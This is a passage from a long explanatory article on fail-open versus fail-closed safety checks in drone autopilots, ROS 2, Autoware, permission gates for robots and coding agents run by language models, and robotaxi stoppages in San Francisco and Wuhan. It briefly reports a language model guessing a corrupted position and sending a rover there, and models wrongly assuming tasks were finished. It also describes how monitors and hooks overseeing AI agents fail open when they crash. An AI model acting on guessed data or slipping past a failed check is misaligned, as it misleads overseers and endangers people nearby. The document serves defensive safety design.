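Before take-off, a pilot or a mission program has to *arm* the drone, which allows its motors to spin. PX4 and ArduPilot, the two best-known open-source autopilots, run a series of checks first and refuse to arm if one fails. The reply sent over MAVLink, the messaging protocol both use, can show whether trying again might work. For example, it is "temporarily rejected" if the drone is still waiting for a GPS position, so the operator can try again, and "failed" if the sensors have to be calibrated first.

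Both autopilots also let owners skip checks, for good reason. A drone that flies only inside a warehouse will never get a GPS position, and a developer testing software at a desk may power the flight controller from a laptop. Safety depends on whether the next person to fly the drone can see that a check was skipped.

In recent versions, PX4 can be set to refuse to arm without GPS, arm with a warning, or arm without one. The last two options are both fail-open, but if there is no warning, the check also passes silently and the operator isn't alerted to the missing GPS.

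To switch off PX4's power supply check, the owner has to set the parameter CBRK_SUPPLY_CHK to 894281. Nobody is likely to type that number by accident. But the setting survives a restart, so a developer who switches the check off while working at a desk can easily forget to switch it back on before a flight.

PX4 also lets the builder declare how many distance sensors the drone has. If the number is two, the check before take-off looks for two sensors sending valid data, so the setting works like a short list of required checks. But zero can mean either that the drone has no distance sensors or that the check is turned off, and anyone who reads the setting later can't tell which was meant.

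For years, ArduPilot had a parameter called ARMING_CHECK that listed the checks to run. The default was all of them, but an owner who wanted to drop only the compass check had to list all the others. If an update later added a new check, it didn't run for that owner because it wasn't on the list. Newer versions use ARMING_SKIPCHK, which lists the checks to skip, so a new check runs unless the owner opts out. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning, because a forgotten entry now causes a refusal to arm.

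Skipped checks are still hard to see in ArduPilot. It warns at arming if the owner has turned off every check, but not if the owner has skipped only some. SYS_STATUS has a single bit for all the pre-arm checks, and ArduPilot sets it based only on the checks that are still enabled, so skipping a failing compass check can change the bit from "error" to "healthy". Once the drone is armed, the bit is always "healthy", so the operator learns nothing from it during the flight.

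MAVLink has an option that accepts an existing compass calibration as valid without repeating it. Its description recommends this after someone reloads the drone's parameters, which clears the record that the calibration was valid. This is sensible if the compass hasn't changed, but the drone can't confirm that. If someone has replaced the compass, the drone accepts the old calibration without any check that it is valid for the new one.

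### Stale reports in ROS 2

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a set of software libraries that many robots use to pass messages between their programs. Each program can report its condition in a diagnostic message, which has a name, a short text and one of four levels: OK (0), WARN (1), ERROR (2) or STALE (3). STALE is the closest of these to the unknown verdict, and software that looks only for errors will miss it:

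```
if level == ERROR: stop    # a stale report does not stop the robot
if level >= ERROR: stop    # errors and stale reports both stop it
if level != OK:    stop    # warnings stop it too
```

Using zero for OK carries the risk described for Ariane 5's status codes. A new ROS message starts with its numbers set to zero, so if a programmer forgets to set the level, it will be OK by default. ROS 2's library for sending diagnostics prevents this false OK. Before running each check, it sets the level to ERROR and the text to "No message was set", so a check that finishes without setting a result reports an error.

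Another program, the *aggregator*, collects the reports and sorts them into groups such as "sensors" or "motors". An engineer can list the expected reports by name, and any that never arrive then appear as missing. The engineer can instead give the number of reports expected in a group. Without either setting, the aggregator starts tracking a report only when it first arrives. It then marks the report as stale if no update comes within a time limit, five seconds by default.

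The last method can't detect a check that never started. If the delivery robot's lidar program crashes during start-up, it never sends a report that could become stale. The five-second default is fine for a technician watching a screen, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in that time, so a program that decides whether to brake needs a much shorter limit.

The aggregator also has an option called `discard_stale`, which removes stale reports from its output. This is useful for equipment that people routinely unplug, such as a joystick. But suppose one sensor in a group of five stops reporting while the other four stay OK. By default, the stale report gives the whole group the level ERROR. With `discard_stale` switched on, the aggregator removes that report and gives the group the level OK. If the engineer has also configured the aggregator to expect five reports, the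 missing report should bring back the ERROR. Unplugging a sensor is a good way to test whether the group's status shows the failure.

### From a missing report to a stop in Autoware

ROS 2's aggregator reports the robot's condition, but another program has to act on it. Autoware, an open-source driving system built on ROS 2, uses diagnostic reports to determine which driving modes are available. Its developers define a graph of the reports each mode depends on. Autonomous driving might require a working position estimate, a working planner and at least one of two lidars. If a report doesn't arrive within its time limit, Autoware treats it as stale. The stale status spreads to everything that depends on the report and makes autonomous driving unavailable, unless the graph allows for a backup such as the second lidar.

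A separate program, the minimal risk manoeuvre handler, chooses how to stop the vehicle. Depending on its settings and on what is still working, it can make the vehicle pull over, brake gently in the lane or make an emergency stop. If the handler finds none of these available, it orders the emergency stop anyway.

The handler also orders an emergency stop if the graph's message listing the available modes does not arrive for longer than a time limit, half a second by default. It does not order the vehicle to pull over or brake gently, because without that message there is no evidence that the parts needed for a gentler stop are working.

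This is fail-closed at two levels, since both a missing sensor report and a missing summary stop the car. However, a fault in the reporting software produces the harshest stop, even if the rest of the car is working perfectly. From 10 metres per second, braking at 1 m/s² takes 50 metres and gives a driver behind ten seconds to react. Braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 20 metres and gives the driver four seconds.

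The graph is a required-check list, so it covers only the reports listed in it. If a developer adds a radar but forgets to add its report to the graph, the radar can fail without affecting any driving mode.

### Bugs that crashed nothing

Software can also break a safety rule without crashing or sending an error. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happened in robots already in use or close to it. They recorded a robot's internal messages during a demonstration or test, changed some of the values, and replayed the messages to the software. Ordinary robustness tests of this kind look only for crashes, but the team also checked *invariants*, which are rules that must always hold, such as a speed limit or a maximum time between messages.

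Only one of the nine systems in the paper, an unmanned ground vehicle called System A, came with a written safety specification. Testers found 27 bugs in it, 22 of them only by checking an invariant. Across all nine systems, the paper's table lists 38 of 75 bugs as found only this way, although the text and table are inconsistent for two of the smaller systems. Without System A, the share falls to 16 of 48, or one third. The testers had to work out the rules for the other systems from manuals and normal behaviour, so they probably missed some violations.

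In several systems, a negative speed command or a NaN caused the robot to break its speed limit. Zizyte and colleagues suspected that developers had tested for "not (speed < limit)". That would explain the negative commands, because −10 is less than any speed limit. It wouldn't explain the NaN, which that test rejects. A simpler test lets both through:

```
if speed > limit:              reject    # -10 and NaN both pass
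if not (speed < limit):        reject    # -10 passes, NaN does not
if not (abs(speed) <= limit):  reject    # neither passes
```

ArduPilot exceeded its speed limit even with unaltered messages. The speed along each axis was within the limit, but the combined speed was not. With a limit of 5 metres per second, for example, a drone moving north at 4 and east at 4 is flying at about 5.7.

The timing rules come closest to covering a missing report. Where a manual gave no maximum time between messages, the testers flagged any gap three times as long as the longest normal one. On System A, these gaps led them to places where the software could enter an infinite loop. A program stuck in a loop may never send another report, but a test for crashes won't catch it because the program is still running.

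In one case, the testers reported that an assistance robot could hit itself with its own arm. The developers did not fix the bug, and the robot later hit itself during use, damaging the tool at the end of its arm beyond repair.

The open-source projects have changed a good deal since 2021, so these counts are weak evidence about their current versions. The testers also chose inputs meant to cause failures, so the results don't show how often failures occur in normal use.

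### Auditing a supervisor before it flies

An invariant check finds a violation after the software has run, but engineers can examine some decisions beforehand. *Realizability Is Not Enough* does this for *supervisors*, the programs that choose a robot's next action after the last one reports success or failure. Its software generates supervisors from a set of rules, and an auditor then explores every situation each supervisor can reach. The auditor records a violation if an outcome is missing, if an action reports two outcomes at once, or if an outcome arrives from an action the supervisor didn't start.

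The auditor also looks for situations from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. It found one in a simulated delivery robot, whose rules assumed that a failed action would eventually succeed if the robot kept trying. The generated supervisor could stop trying to move, so the move never reported success and the assumption no longer held. The supervisor then kept trying to put items down without ever moving again. The program that generated the supervisor had accepted this as correct because the supervisor was required to finish the delivery only if the assumption held.

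When an audit runs out of time, its result is unknown and the software fails open. It marks the audit as incomplete and displays a warning but still builds the supervisor, and no setting prevents this. The paper recommends rejecting such a supervisor unless a designer explicitly accepts it, but users have to add this fail-closed rule themselves. Every audit in the experiments finished, the slowest in 75 milliseconds.

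A different analysis checks whether a supervisor could avoid meeting its requirements by making the assumptions fail. This one did reach its 12-hour limit, on one handwritten version of the delivery task, and the software built the supervisor anyway. The analysis has a setting that stops the build if the result is incomplete, but the researchers left it off in every experiment and treated the analysis as advisory.

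The audit uses a model where every action eventually reports something. A real program may crash and report nothing, so the running robot needs a timeout that counts a missing report as a failure. The researchers' system can do this, and the supervisor then follows the same recovery steps as for any other failure.

They also flew a small quadcopter under these supervisors more than a dozen times. On several flights, the external position-tracking system briefly dropped out. Each time, the onboard software abandoned the planned path and reported a failure, and the supervisor landed and disarmed the drone. The researchers didn't count the outcomes systematically, so the flights show that the response can work but not how reliably.

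### A proven monitor that can go silent

Formal proof can also cover the monitor that checks a robot while it moves. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a monitor for a four-wheeled robot intended to inspect nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software sends speed commands to a small program called the interceptor, which forwards them to the wheels. If the lidar detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, the monitor sends a stop message, and the interceptor replaces the speed commands with zero. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path.

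The interceptor has been proved to send only zero speed after a stop request and to forward every command unchanged when there is no such request. The proof is sound, but the second property makes the design fail-open, because the interceptor can't distinguish a monitor that detects no obstacle from one that has crashed.

A lost lidar signal could have the same effect. In the code printed in the paper, the monitor checks distances only when a lidar message arrives, so if the messages stop, it sends no stop request. The navigation software might halt the robot instead, since it can stop when its sensor data is too old. But that safeguard depends on the `expected_update_rate` setting, whose default of zero allows unlimited time between readings.

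Reversing the interceptor's rule would close both gaps:

```
published rule:    if a stop is requested: send zero
                   else: forward the command

fail-closed rule:  if "path clear" arrived in the last 0.2 seconds:
                       forward the command
                   else: send zero
```

The monitor would then have to keep sending permission, each time only after examining a new scan. If the lidar, the monitor or the connection between them failed, the robot would stop within a fifth of a second.

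The proof about the monitor also has limits, some of which Benjumea and colleagues point out. It shows that whenever the monitor records an obstacle as too close, it will eventually record that the robot has stopped, but not how soon, because their proof tool can't express deadlines. If the lidar scans ten times a second and the robot moves at half a metre per second, the robot covers the entire 5 centimetres between two scans. The monitor also records the robot as stopped as soon as it sends the stop message, without measuring the robot's speed, so the proven property would hold even if the message never reached the wheels.

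The researchers say their guarantees do not cover perception errors, message delays or motor faults. They also acknowledge that the monitor shares the robot's lidar and computer with the navigation software it checks, so a single fault can disable both. They call the work a proof of concept and say a final version should ideally have separate computers and redundant sensors.

They also warn that a stopped robot isn't necessarily safe, particularly near a hazard. They want a later version of the monitor to guide the robot back to a door along a stored route. A robot that has lost its only lidar would have trouble following that route, so the monitor would need another way to find the robot's position.

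## Permission gates for robots and agents run by language models

The navigation software in Benjumea and colleagues' robot sends speed commands, which a monitor can check against a distance measured by lidar. Other robots follow plans written by a language model. If a person says "bring the medicine from the table to the nurse", the model might list steps such as driving to the table, grasping the bottle and handing it over. A *permission gate* is a safety monitor that checks each step before the robot's controller carries it out. Besides distances, it may need to check whether the bottle is the right one and whether the gripper is still holding it.

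Researchers published several designs for permission gates in 2026. The gates generally refuse permission when they lack important information, but the experiments reveal little about what happens when a gate loses its own data or crashes.

### Why a convincing plan still needs a check

If a language model is told that a mug is on the table, "drive to the table and pick up the mug" is a sensible plan. The plan reads just as well if somebody has since moved the mug, because its wording doesn't depend on where the mug is now.

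*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines a *silent physical-action failure* as a case where the system authorises an action that the real situation rules out or that the evidence is too weak to justify. The definition therefore includes the fail-closed rule, and a robot that drives into an unseen part of an aisle has failed even if it hits nothing.

In Or's example, a warehouse robot receives the instruction to move to a pallet and proposes to drive at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must keep a margin of 0.2 metres:

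stopping distance = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

Suppose a robot is told to move to a pallet, but something blocks its sensors' view, so they can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because moving to a pallet is not harmful in itself. The motor controller may also pass it if it relies on an old map that shows a clear aisle. A permission gate should also check whether the evidence is good enough for this movement. Instead of refusing the command, the gate could limit the robot to 1 metre per second, because at that speed it needs only about 0.76 metres to stop.

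Or's paper is a literature review without experiments. He chose sources for their relevance and doesn't claim to cover the whole field. He published the paper under the name of STATE16, the company he founded and leads as chief executive. The review helps define the problem, but it can't show how often such failures happen or how many a gate would prevent.

There is some experimental evidence that language models act on bad data. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a language model directs a drone and a rover, and the rover waits for the drone to report a position. In one test, the software marked the position as corrupted. Without an enforced gate, the model estimated the position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. This is worse than the NaN that a comparison failed to catch, because the model replaces the missing value with a guess that looks like a valid coordinate, so a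 later check for missing data would not detect the problem.

With the gate, the system caught every case it should have, but the reported interval for that rate is 68% to 100%, so there were probably only about eight cases.

Language models can also act on outdated information. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, one of the main failures was continuing with the original plan after the environment had changed. For example, a model kept retrying a blocked route instead of checking what had happened. Models also assumed that a task was finished because a tool call had succeeded. A robot's planner could similarly assume that it has grasped an object because its gripper closed, but *Physical AI* points out that a closed gripper doesn't prove a secure grasp. A gate therefore has to check both a proposed action and its result.

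### Guards, invariants and abort conditions

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) describes SafeGate, a safety gate for robots controlled by language models. SafeGate first gives a language model the command, a description of the scene, any known facts about the user and a statement of the robot's abilities. The model lists possible hazards and missing facts. It is instructed to flag unknown facts about the user rather than assume they are harmless. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", one missing fact is the daughter's age.

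The software then tries to match each hazard to a template containing conditions that would prevent it. The researchers wrote the first templates themselves, based on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. Ordinary code makes the final decision by applying these rules in order:

1. Reject the command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard, as with an order to throw a knife at someone.
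2. Defer if it is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no matching template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if the language model is unsure that it has correctly identified a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

Deferring usually means asking the user a question. If a template is missing, the robot has to wait until somebody adds one.

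The four deferral rules are fail-closed, but the last rule grants permission by default. If the language model's report lists no hazards and no missing facts, SafeGate authorises the command. This is correct if the command is harmless, but wrong if the model failed to detect a hazard. SafeGate would also authorise the command if a failed model call produced an empty report, unless other code rejected the report first. The model is supposed to examine 12 combinations of hazard type and context, which could serve as a list of required checks.

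For an authorised command, SafeGate compiles a *task safety contract* from the templates. A *guard* must be true before a particular action, and an *invariant* must be true throughout the task. An *abort condition* describes a danger that must never occur. If the daughter turns out to be an adult, the contract for the coffee might include:

```
guard      before handing over the mug:   the mug has a lid
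invariant  throughout the task:           the mug is upright
abort      if this ever becomes true:     a child is within 0.5 m of the mug
```

A planner, which can be another language model, then writes a plan. Before the robot moves, a verifier works through the plan step by step and looks for anything that would break the contract. If a set number of repairs doesn't fix the plan, SafeGate rejects the command. Once the robot starts, a runtime monitor repeats the checks using current data:

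```
before each action:  check its guards and all abort conditions
after each action:   check all invariants and all abort conditions
on any violation:    record it, halt, refuse every later action
```

The halt is latched, so the planner cannot get past it by proposing the same action again.

The monitor checks only between actions. If "carry the mug to the bedroom" is a single action lasting 20 seconds, the mug could tip over at the start and the monitor wouldn't check it until the end. A continuous check on the mug's angle would catch this sooner.

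### When the scene data lack a variable

SafeGate defers a command if a critical fact is missing before the task begins. But Obi and colleagues don't specify what happens if the scene data later lack a variable that a guard needs. For example, if the camera can't see the top of a mug, the monitor has no value for "the mug has a lid" and might halt, skip the guard or treat the missing value as false.

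In a related case, SafeGate generates a warning if a condition in the contract contains a term it doesn't recognise. The paper doesn't explain whether the robot can then start work without that condition.

Many programs treat a fact as false if it isn't in their records, as the standard monitors in Ferrando and Malvone's rover example did. That choice is safe for guards and invariants but dangerous for abort conditions:

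| Condition | Example | If missing data count as "false" | Fail-closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | The mug has a lid | Robot halts | Halt unless the condition is true |
| Invariant | The mug is upright | Robot halts | Halt unless the condition is true |
| Abort condition | A child is within 0.5 m | Robot continues | Halt unless the condition is false |

The robot could carry hot coffee past a child after its person detector had crashed, but a programmer who tested only missing guards would conclude that the monitor failed closed.

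### What the SafeGate tests measured

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models acting alone as gates, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robot plans against safety constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o. The benchmark contained 230 written commands, although the published results add up to 229.

| System | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
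|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot defer |

On the clear cases, SafeGate authorised no unsafe commands and withheld permission from only six safe ones, asking a question about four and rejecting two. Zero errors on 100 unsafe commands is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The researchers supplied the benchmark and the first templates, so SafeGate might do worse on commands from other people's homes.

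The ambiguous commands are the closest test of how a gate handles "unknown", and here SafeGate was less cautious than GPT-4o alone. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 13 of the 46. The researchers explain that SafeGate authorises ambiguous commands it can resolve by reasoning, but they don't report how many of those decisions were safe. GPT-4o alone asked about nearly all 46, but it also asked about almost half of the safe commands, which would soon make it tiresome to use.

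A second experiment used 30 hazardous scenarios in simulated homes. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. Ten of the scenarios lacked essential information, such as what was in a bottle the robot was told to bring someone. SELP authorised all ten because it takes its constraints from the command's wording, which contained nothing dangerous. The experiment included no safe scenarios, so a gate that refused everything would also have scored perfectly.

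These figures cover the decision to accept a command. For the runtime monitor, which checks guards, invariants and abort conditions, the researchers report only that it was useful in trials with a real robot, and give no counts of violations caught or missed. SafeGate's halt could be judged with the measures Or proposes, which are how often a gate interrupts invalid actions before the robot commits to them and how often it interrupts valid ones.

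### AuthGuard-R's failure policy

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) is more explicit about what should happen when a gate lacks data. The operator approves a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any limits and an expiry time. The software adds a digital signature so the gate can detect later changes. A language model proposes actions, and the AuthGuard-R gate checks each one against the mission. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically dangerous, and the robot acts only if both gates accept.

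AuthGuard-R rejects an action if a field is missing, the robot's state data are stale, or the checking code raises an error. It returns a reason code and may request clarification or a newly signed mission. The software that converts the model's output into a standard form must not replace an unknown object with the nearest one or guess a destination. This rule would have kept the rover in place when its coordinate was corrupted.

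The error rule might look like this in code:

```
permitted = false
reason = NO_ANSWER
try:
    permitted, reason = check(action, mission, state)
on any error:
    permitted = false
    reason = CHECKER_ERROR

if permitted is TRUE: forward the action
else:                 reject it and report the reason
```

The gate's error handler can deal with an error inside the check, but it can't run if the gate has crashed. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore require the only route to the motors to pass through the gate. They warn that the controller must not execute the language model's original action just because the gate has crashed. For a robot that uses ROS 2, they also recommend a watchdog.

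Their evaluation is small. All 16 unit tests passed, including tests of the rules for trusted state data, and the gate accepted all seven legitimate actions in a separate test. Seven is too few to estimate how often the gate would wrongly block a legitimate action, since a true rate of up to about one in three could still produce no errors. They report no test in which the gate itself crashed, so the rule for that case is a design requirement without experimental support so far. They also have not yet connected the software to a full simulator or a ROS 2 robot.

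A gate can treat a missing battery reading as unknown only if the mission includes a battery condition. In one early mistake, a mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into it. The language model proposed returning to base, and the gate accepted. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

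### Stopping without the gate's permission

A fail-closed gate that has crashed blocks every command, including an order to stop. Suppose a robot is driving towards a staircase at 1 metre per second, and its controller repeats the last speed command until it accepts a new one. If the gate crashes and the planner then sends "stop", the controller won't accept the command without the gate's approval, so the robot keeps rolling.

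Two measures prevent this. Permission to move should expire after a fraction of a second, as in the fail-closed rule for Benjumea and colleagues' robot. The controller should also accept a stop command at any time without passing it through the gate. A faulty program could then stop the robot needlessly, which is usually acceptable indoors but can endanger people on a public road.

Chepuri and Srivastava propose authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help. A separate policy would limit each action to particular situations. That policy should run outside the gate, since one crash could otherwise disable both.

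The emergency actions need different amounts of information:

| Emergency action | What the robot needs to know | If it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop driving | Nothing | Stop anyway |
| Request help | Nothing | Send the request anyway |
| Release force | Whether it is holding a load or pinching someone | Stop tightening the grip and request help |
| Return to a safe position | Where it is and whether the path is clear | Stay where it is |

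A robot may be unable to find its way back, like the nuclear inspection robot without its lidar, so its last resort should be an action that needs no sensor data.

A stop command that cuts power to the whole arm can be unsafe when the robot is holding something. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load, and an arm without brakes may sink. It is safer to stop the arm's movement while keeping the grip closed, and to require a separate check before opening it.

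*LEASH* (2026) describes a task gate that checks the instruction, an action gate that checks each skill before it begins, and a commit gate that checks operations that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper or pouring, immediately before they happen. A robot may have permission to pour tea when it starts lifting the kettle, but somebody may put a hand over the cup before it pours. If the commit gate rejects the operation, the planner can choose a safer action or end the task.

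SafeGate's halt is less flexible because the monitor refuses every later action. If the robot halts while holding a hot mug over someone's lap, the monitor will refuse a command to move the mug to a table. The mug then stays over the person's lap until someone takes it or the arm loses power. A short list of recovery actions, each with its own guard, would let the robot put the mug down without allowing the planner to resume the original task. If the robot can't confirm that the table is clear, it should keep holding the mug and request help.

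### When a coding agent's permission hook fails

Language models also act through software. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can edit files and run commands. Its users can add *hooks*, scripts that run before or after the agent's actions. A hook can reformat a file after an edit, or act as a permission gate and block a risky command.

The *Hooks* documentation describes Cursor's hooks as "fail-open by default". If a hook crashes or times out, the action goes ahead. The `failClosed` option blocks the action instead, and the documentation recommends it for hooks that are critical to security.

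One third-party security tool for AI assistants also fails open by default. Its *Design Decisions* document argues that infrastructure problems should not block a developer's work, and that "security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate". This is sensible for a hook that tidies up code or a scanner that only supplements another check, but it is a poor reason if the hook is the only thing preventing the agent from deleting a database. A reply in a Cursor forum thread, *beforeShellExecution hook*, called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks.

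Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, another coding agent, separates hooks from the permission system. If a hook finishes without returning a decision, the action still has to go through the normal permission process. But if a hook relies on an outside server that isn't connected, the software records an error and continues. Anthropic recommends using the permission system for firm rules, because the filter that determines when some hooks run is only "best-effort".

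Waiting is usually safer for a coding agent than for a robot holding a hot mug, since a command that hasn't run hasn't damaged anything. The main drawback is lost developer time. If an agent runs 500 commands a day and its security hook times out once in 1,000, failing closed would block one command every two days. A single retry would prevent most of these blocks, as with the delivery robot's missing reports. Cursor could also make `failClosed` the default for hooks that grant permission and leave it off for hooks that format files. Then, if a permission hook failed, a developer who had forgotten the setting would get a blocked command rather than an unchecked one.

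## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic and what failing closed costs

A robotaxi that stops to wait for permission can block a traffic lane with a passenger inside and hold up an ambulance, whereas a coding agent that waits usually delays a developer by a few minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars added to gridlock because staff could not keep up with requests for confirmation from some of them. On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on busy roads in Wuhan, China, some of them in the fast lane.

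Moving out of the way can be worse than staying stopped. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to clear the lane while she was still under the car.

### Waiting for an answer at a dark traffic light

The San Francisco power cut affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed cars by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

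When a traffic light is dark, drivers take the cautious option and treat the intersection as a four-way stop, where every car halts and then takes its turn. This slows traffic but keeps it moving. Waymo had programmed its cars to follow this rule, but a car could also request confirmation of its choice from a staff member. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

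That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. Waymo did not say how many requests there were, how long the waits lasted or how many cars blocked a street, so its post doesn't show how often the precaution went wrong.

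Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculated that the power cut might have taken down the mobile network, or that the cars might have rejected everything the staff recommended. He also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo's account fits this last idea best, although it doesn't rule out the others.

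### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

A simple queue shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the cars send 20 requests a minute and staff can answer 15:

requests waiting = (20 − 15) × 60 minutes = 300

wait for a new request = 300 ÷ 15 = 20 minutes

Staff answer three of every four requests, yet after an hour a car that asks for help waits 20 minutes. At a busy intersection, one car stopped for that long can hold up hundreds of others.

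The real backlog would be smaller because a stopped car sends no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 600 cars, and each one sends a request after every 30 minutes of driving. At first, they send 20 requests a minute. Once 150 cars, a quarter of the fleet, are stopped in the street waiting for answers, the other 450 send only 15 requests a minute, and the staff can keep up. The backlog then levels off, with a wait of ten minutes.

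The company could hire a third more staff, but the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day. Reducing requests is cheaper. If each car asked 30% less often, staff would receive 14 requests a minute and no lasting backlog would form. Waymo took this approach when it announced software updates that tell its cars about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively".

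This is better than removing the confirmation step, because the car gets evidence that can resolve the uncertainty. But a report of a power cut doesn't prove that a particular light is off. The light may be red, and the camera may be missing it because of sun glare. If the car then treats the intersection as a four-way stop, it may pull out in front of drivers who have a green light, so it should also check that the cross traffic is stopping.

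The order in which the cars get answers also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five of them are waiting in one lane, the car at the back can't act on an answer until the four in front have moved. He pointed out that this may be hard for a company to manage if its system treats each car as independent.

Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans, coordinate with the mayor's team and update its training for first responders. It had already trained more than 25,000 of them. Smith wants developers and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overloaded staff and cars that block the road. He argued that police and fire crews in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies.

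Smith also questioned whether a car that waits like this should be classified as Level 4, since a Level 4 car is not supposed to depend on a person stepping in. He accepts the label if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate. For four years he has urged SAE to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere does not qualify.

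### A hundred cars on Wuhan's main roads

*Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* (Singh) reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, its largest fleet in China. At about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, the city's traffic police began to receive reports of Apollo Go cars that would not move. Videos showed them on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing (Zhang, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, 2026).

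A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters reported. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some people were stuck for nearly two hours. One passenger saw an on-screen message saying staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, according to AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

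Help was unreliable in other ways. One passenger got through on the car's SOS button within seconds and left after a short conversation. Another pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

A company that can rescue one stranded passenger in a few minutes may need hours when 100 cars stop together. If it has ten crews, and each takes 15 minutes to reach a car and move it, clearing all 100 takes two and a half hours, even if traffic doesn't delay the crews. If faults were occasional and independent, the company would hardly ever need that many crews, but when cars share a fault, they all need help at once.

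### What stopped the cars

The police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", which could mean almost anything. Other people offered more specific explanations:

| Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| A network fault | Apollo Go's customer service, to a passenger |
| A safety self-check, triggered by an unexpected event | An unnamed industry insider, to the news outlet The Paper |
| A lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" stop | A commentary in July, which gave no source |

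The first two appear in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The third comes from 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the stoppage. All three could be true, because a network fault could have cut the connection and caused each car's self-check to fail. But a faulty software update could also have triggered the self-checks, and a lost connection alone doesn't explain why most of the city's 1,000 cars were not reported as stopped.

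The insider told The Paper that Waymo's cars had stopped in San Francisco for a similar reason, under a required "minimal risk" rule. Waymo says instead that its cars could handle dark traffic signals and that the delays came from the queue for confirmation.

None of the explanations accounts for where the cars stopped. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) pointed out that robotaxi designers generally intend a car to pull over when something goes wrong, but these cars halted where they were. If only the cloud connection had failed, their cameras, lidar and brakes should still have worked, and a car that could drive itself without the cloud could have reached the roadside.

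According to FintecDaily, Baidu had not published a cause or any details of its repairs by 5 September 2026. An official at Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April that the findings would become public. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the cause either. The theory that the cars failed closed when they lost their connection to the cloud remains plausible but unconfirmed.

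### Collisions without reported injuries

Reports also differ on whether anyone crashed into the stopped cars. The Spanish news agency EFE wrote in *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) that there were no accidents or injuries. Tech Brew reported some collisions but no injuries, and the July commentary in 凤凰网科技 mentioned several rear-end crashes.

The most detailed evidence comes from Wired, as reported in Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*. Wired found signs of at least three crashes in social media posts. One driver uploaded dashcam footage and said the car in front had swerved around a stationary robotaxi, leaving him too little time to avoid it. Another person confirmed that she had driven past a van that had rear-ended a robotaxi.

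There were probably at least three collisions. EFE may have relied on an official record that left out minor crashes, and a driver has little reason to invent footage of his own collision. The police said nobody was hurt, and none of these reports contradicts that.

### The restart and China's new standard

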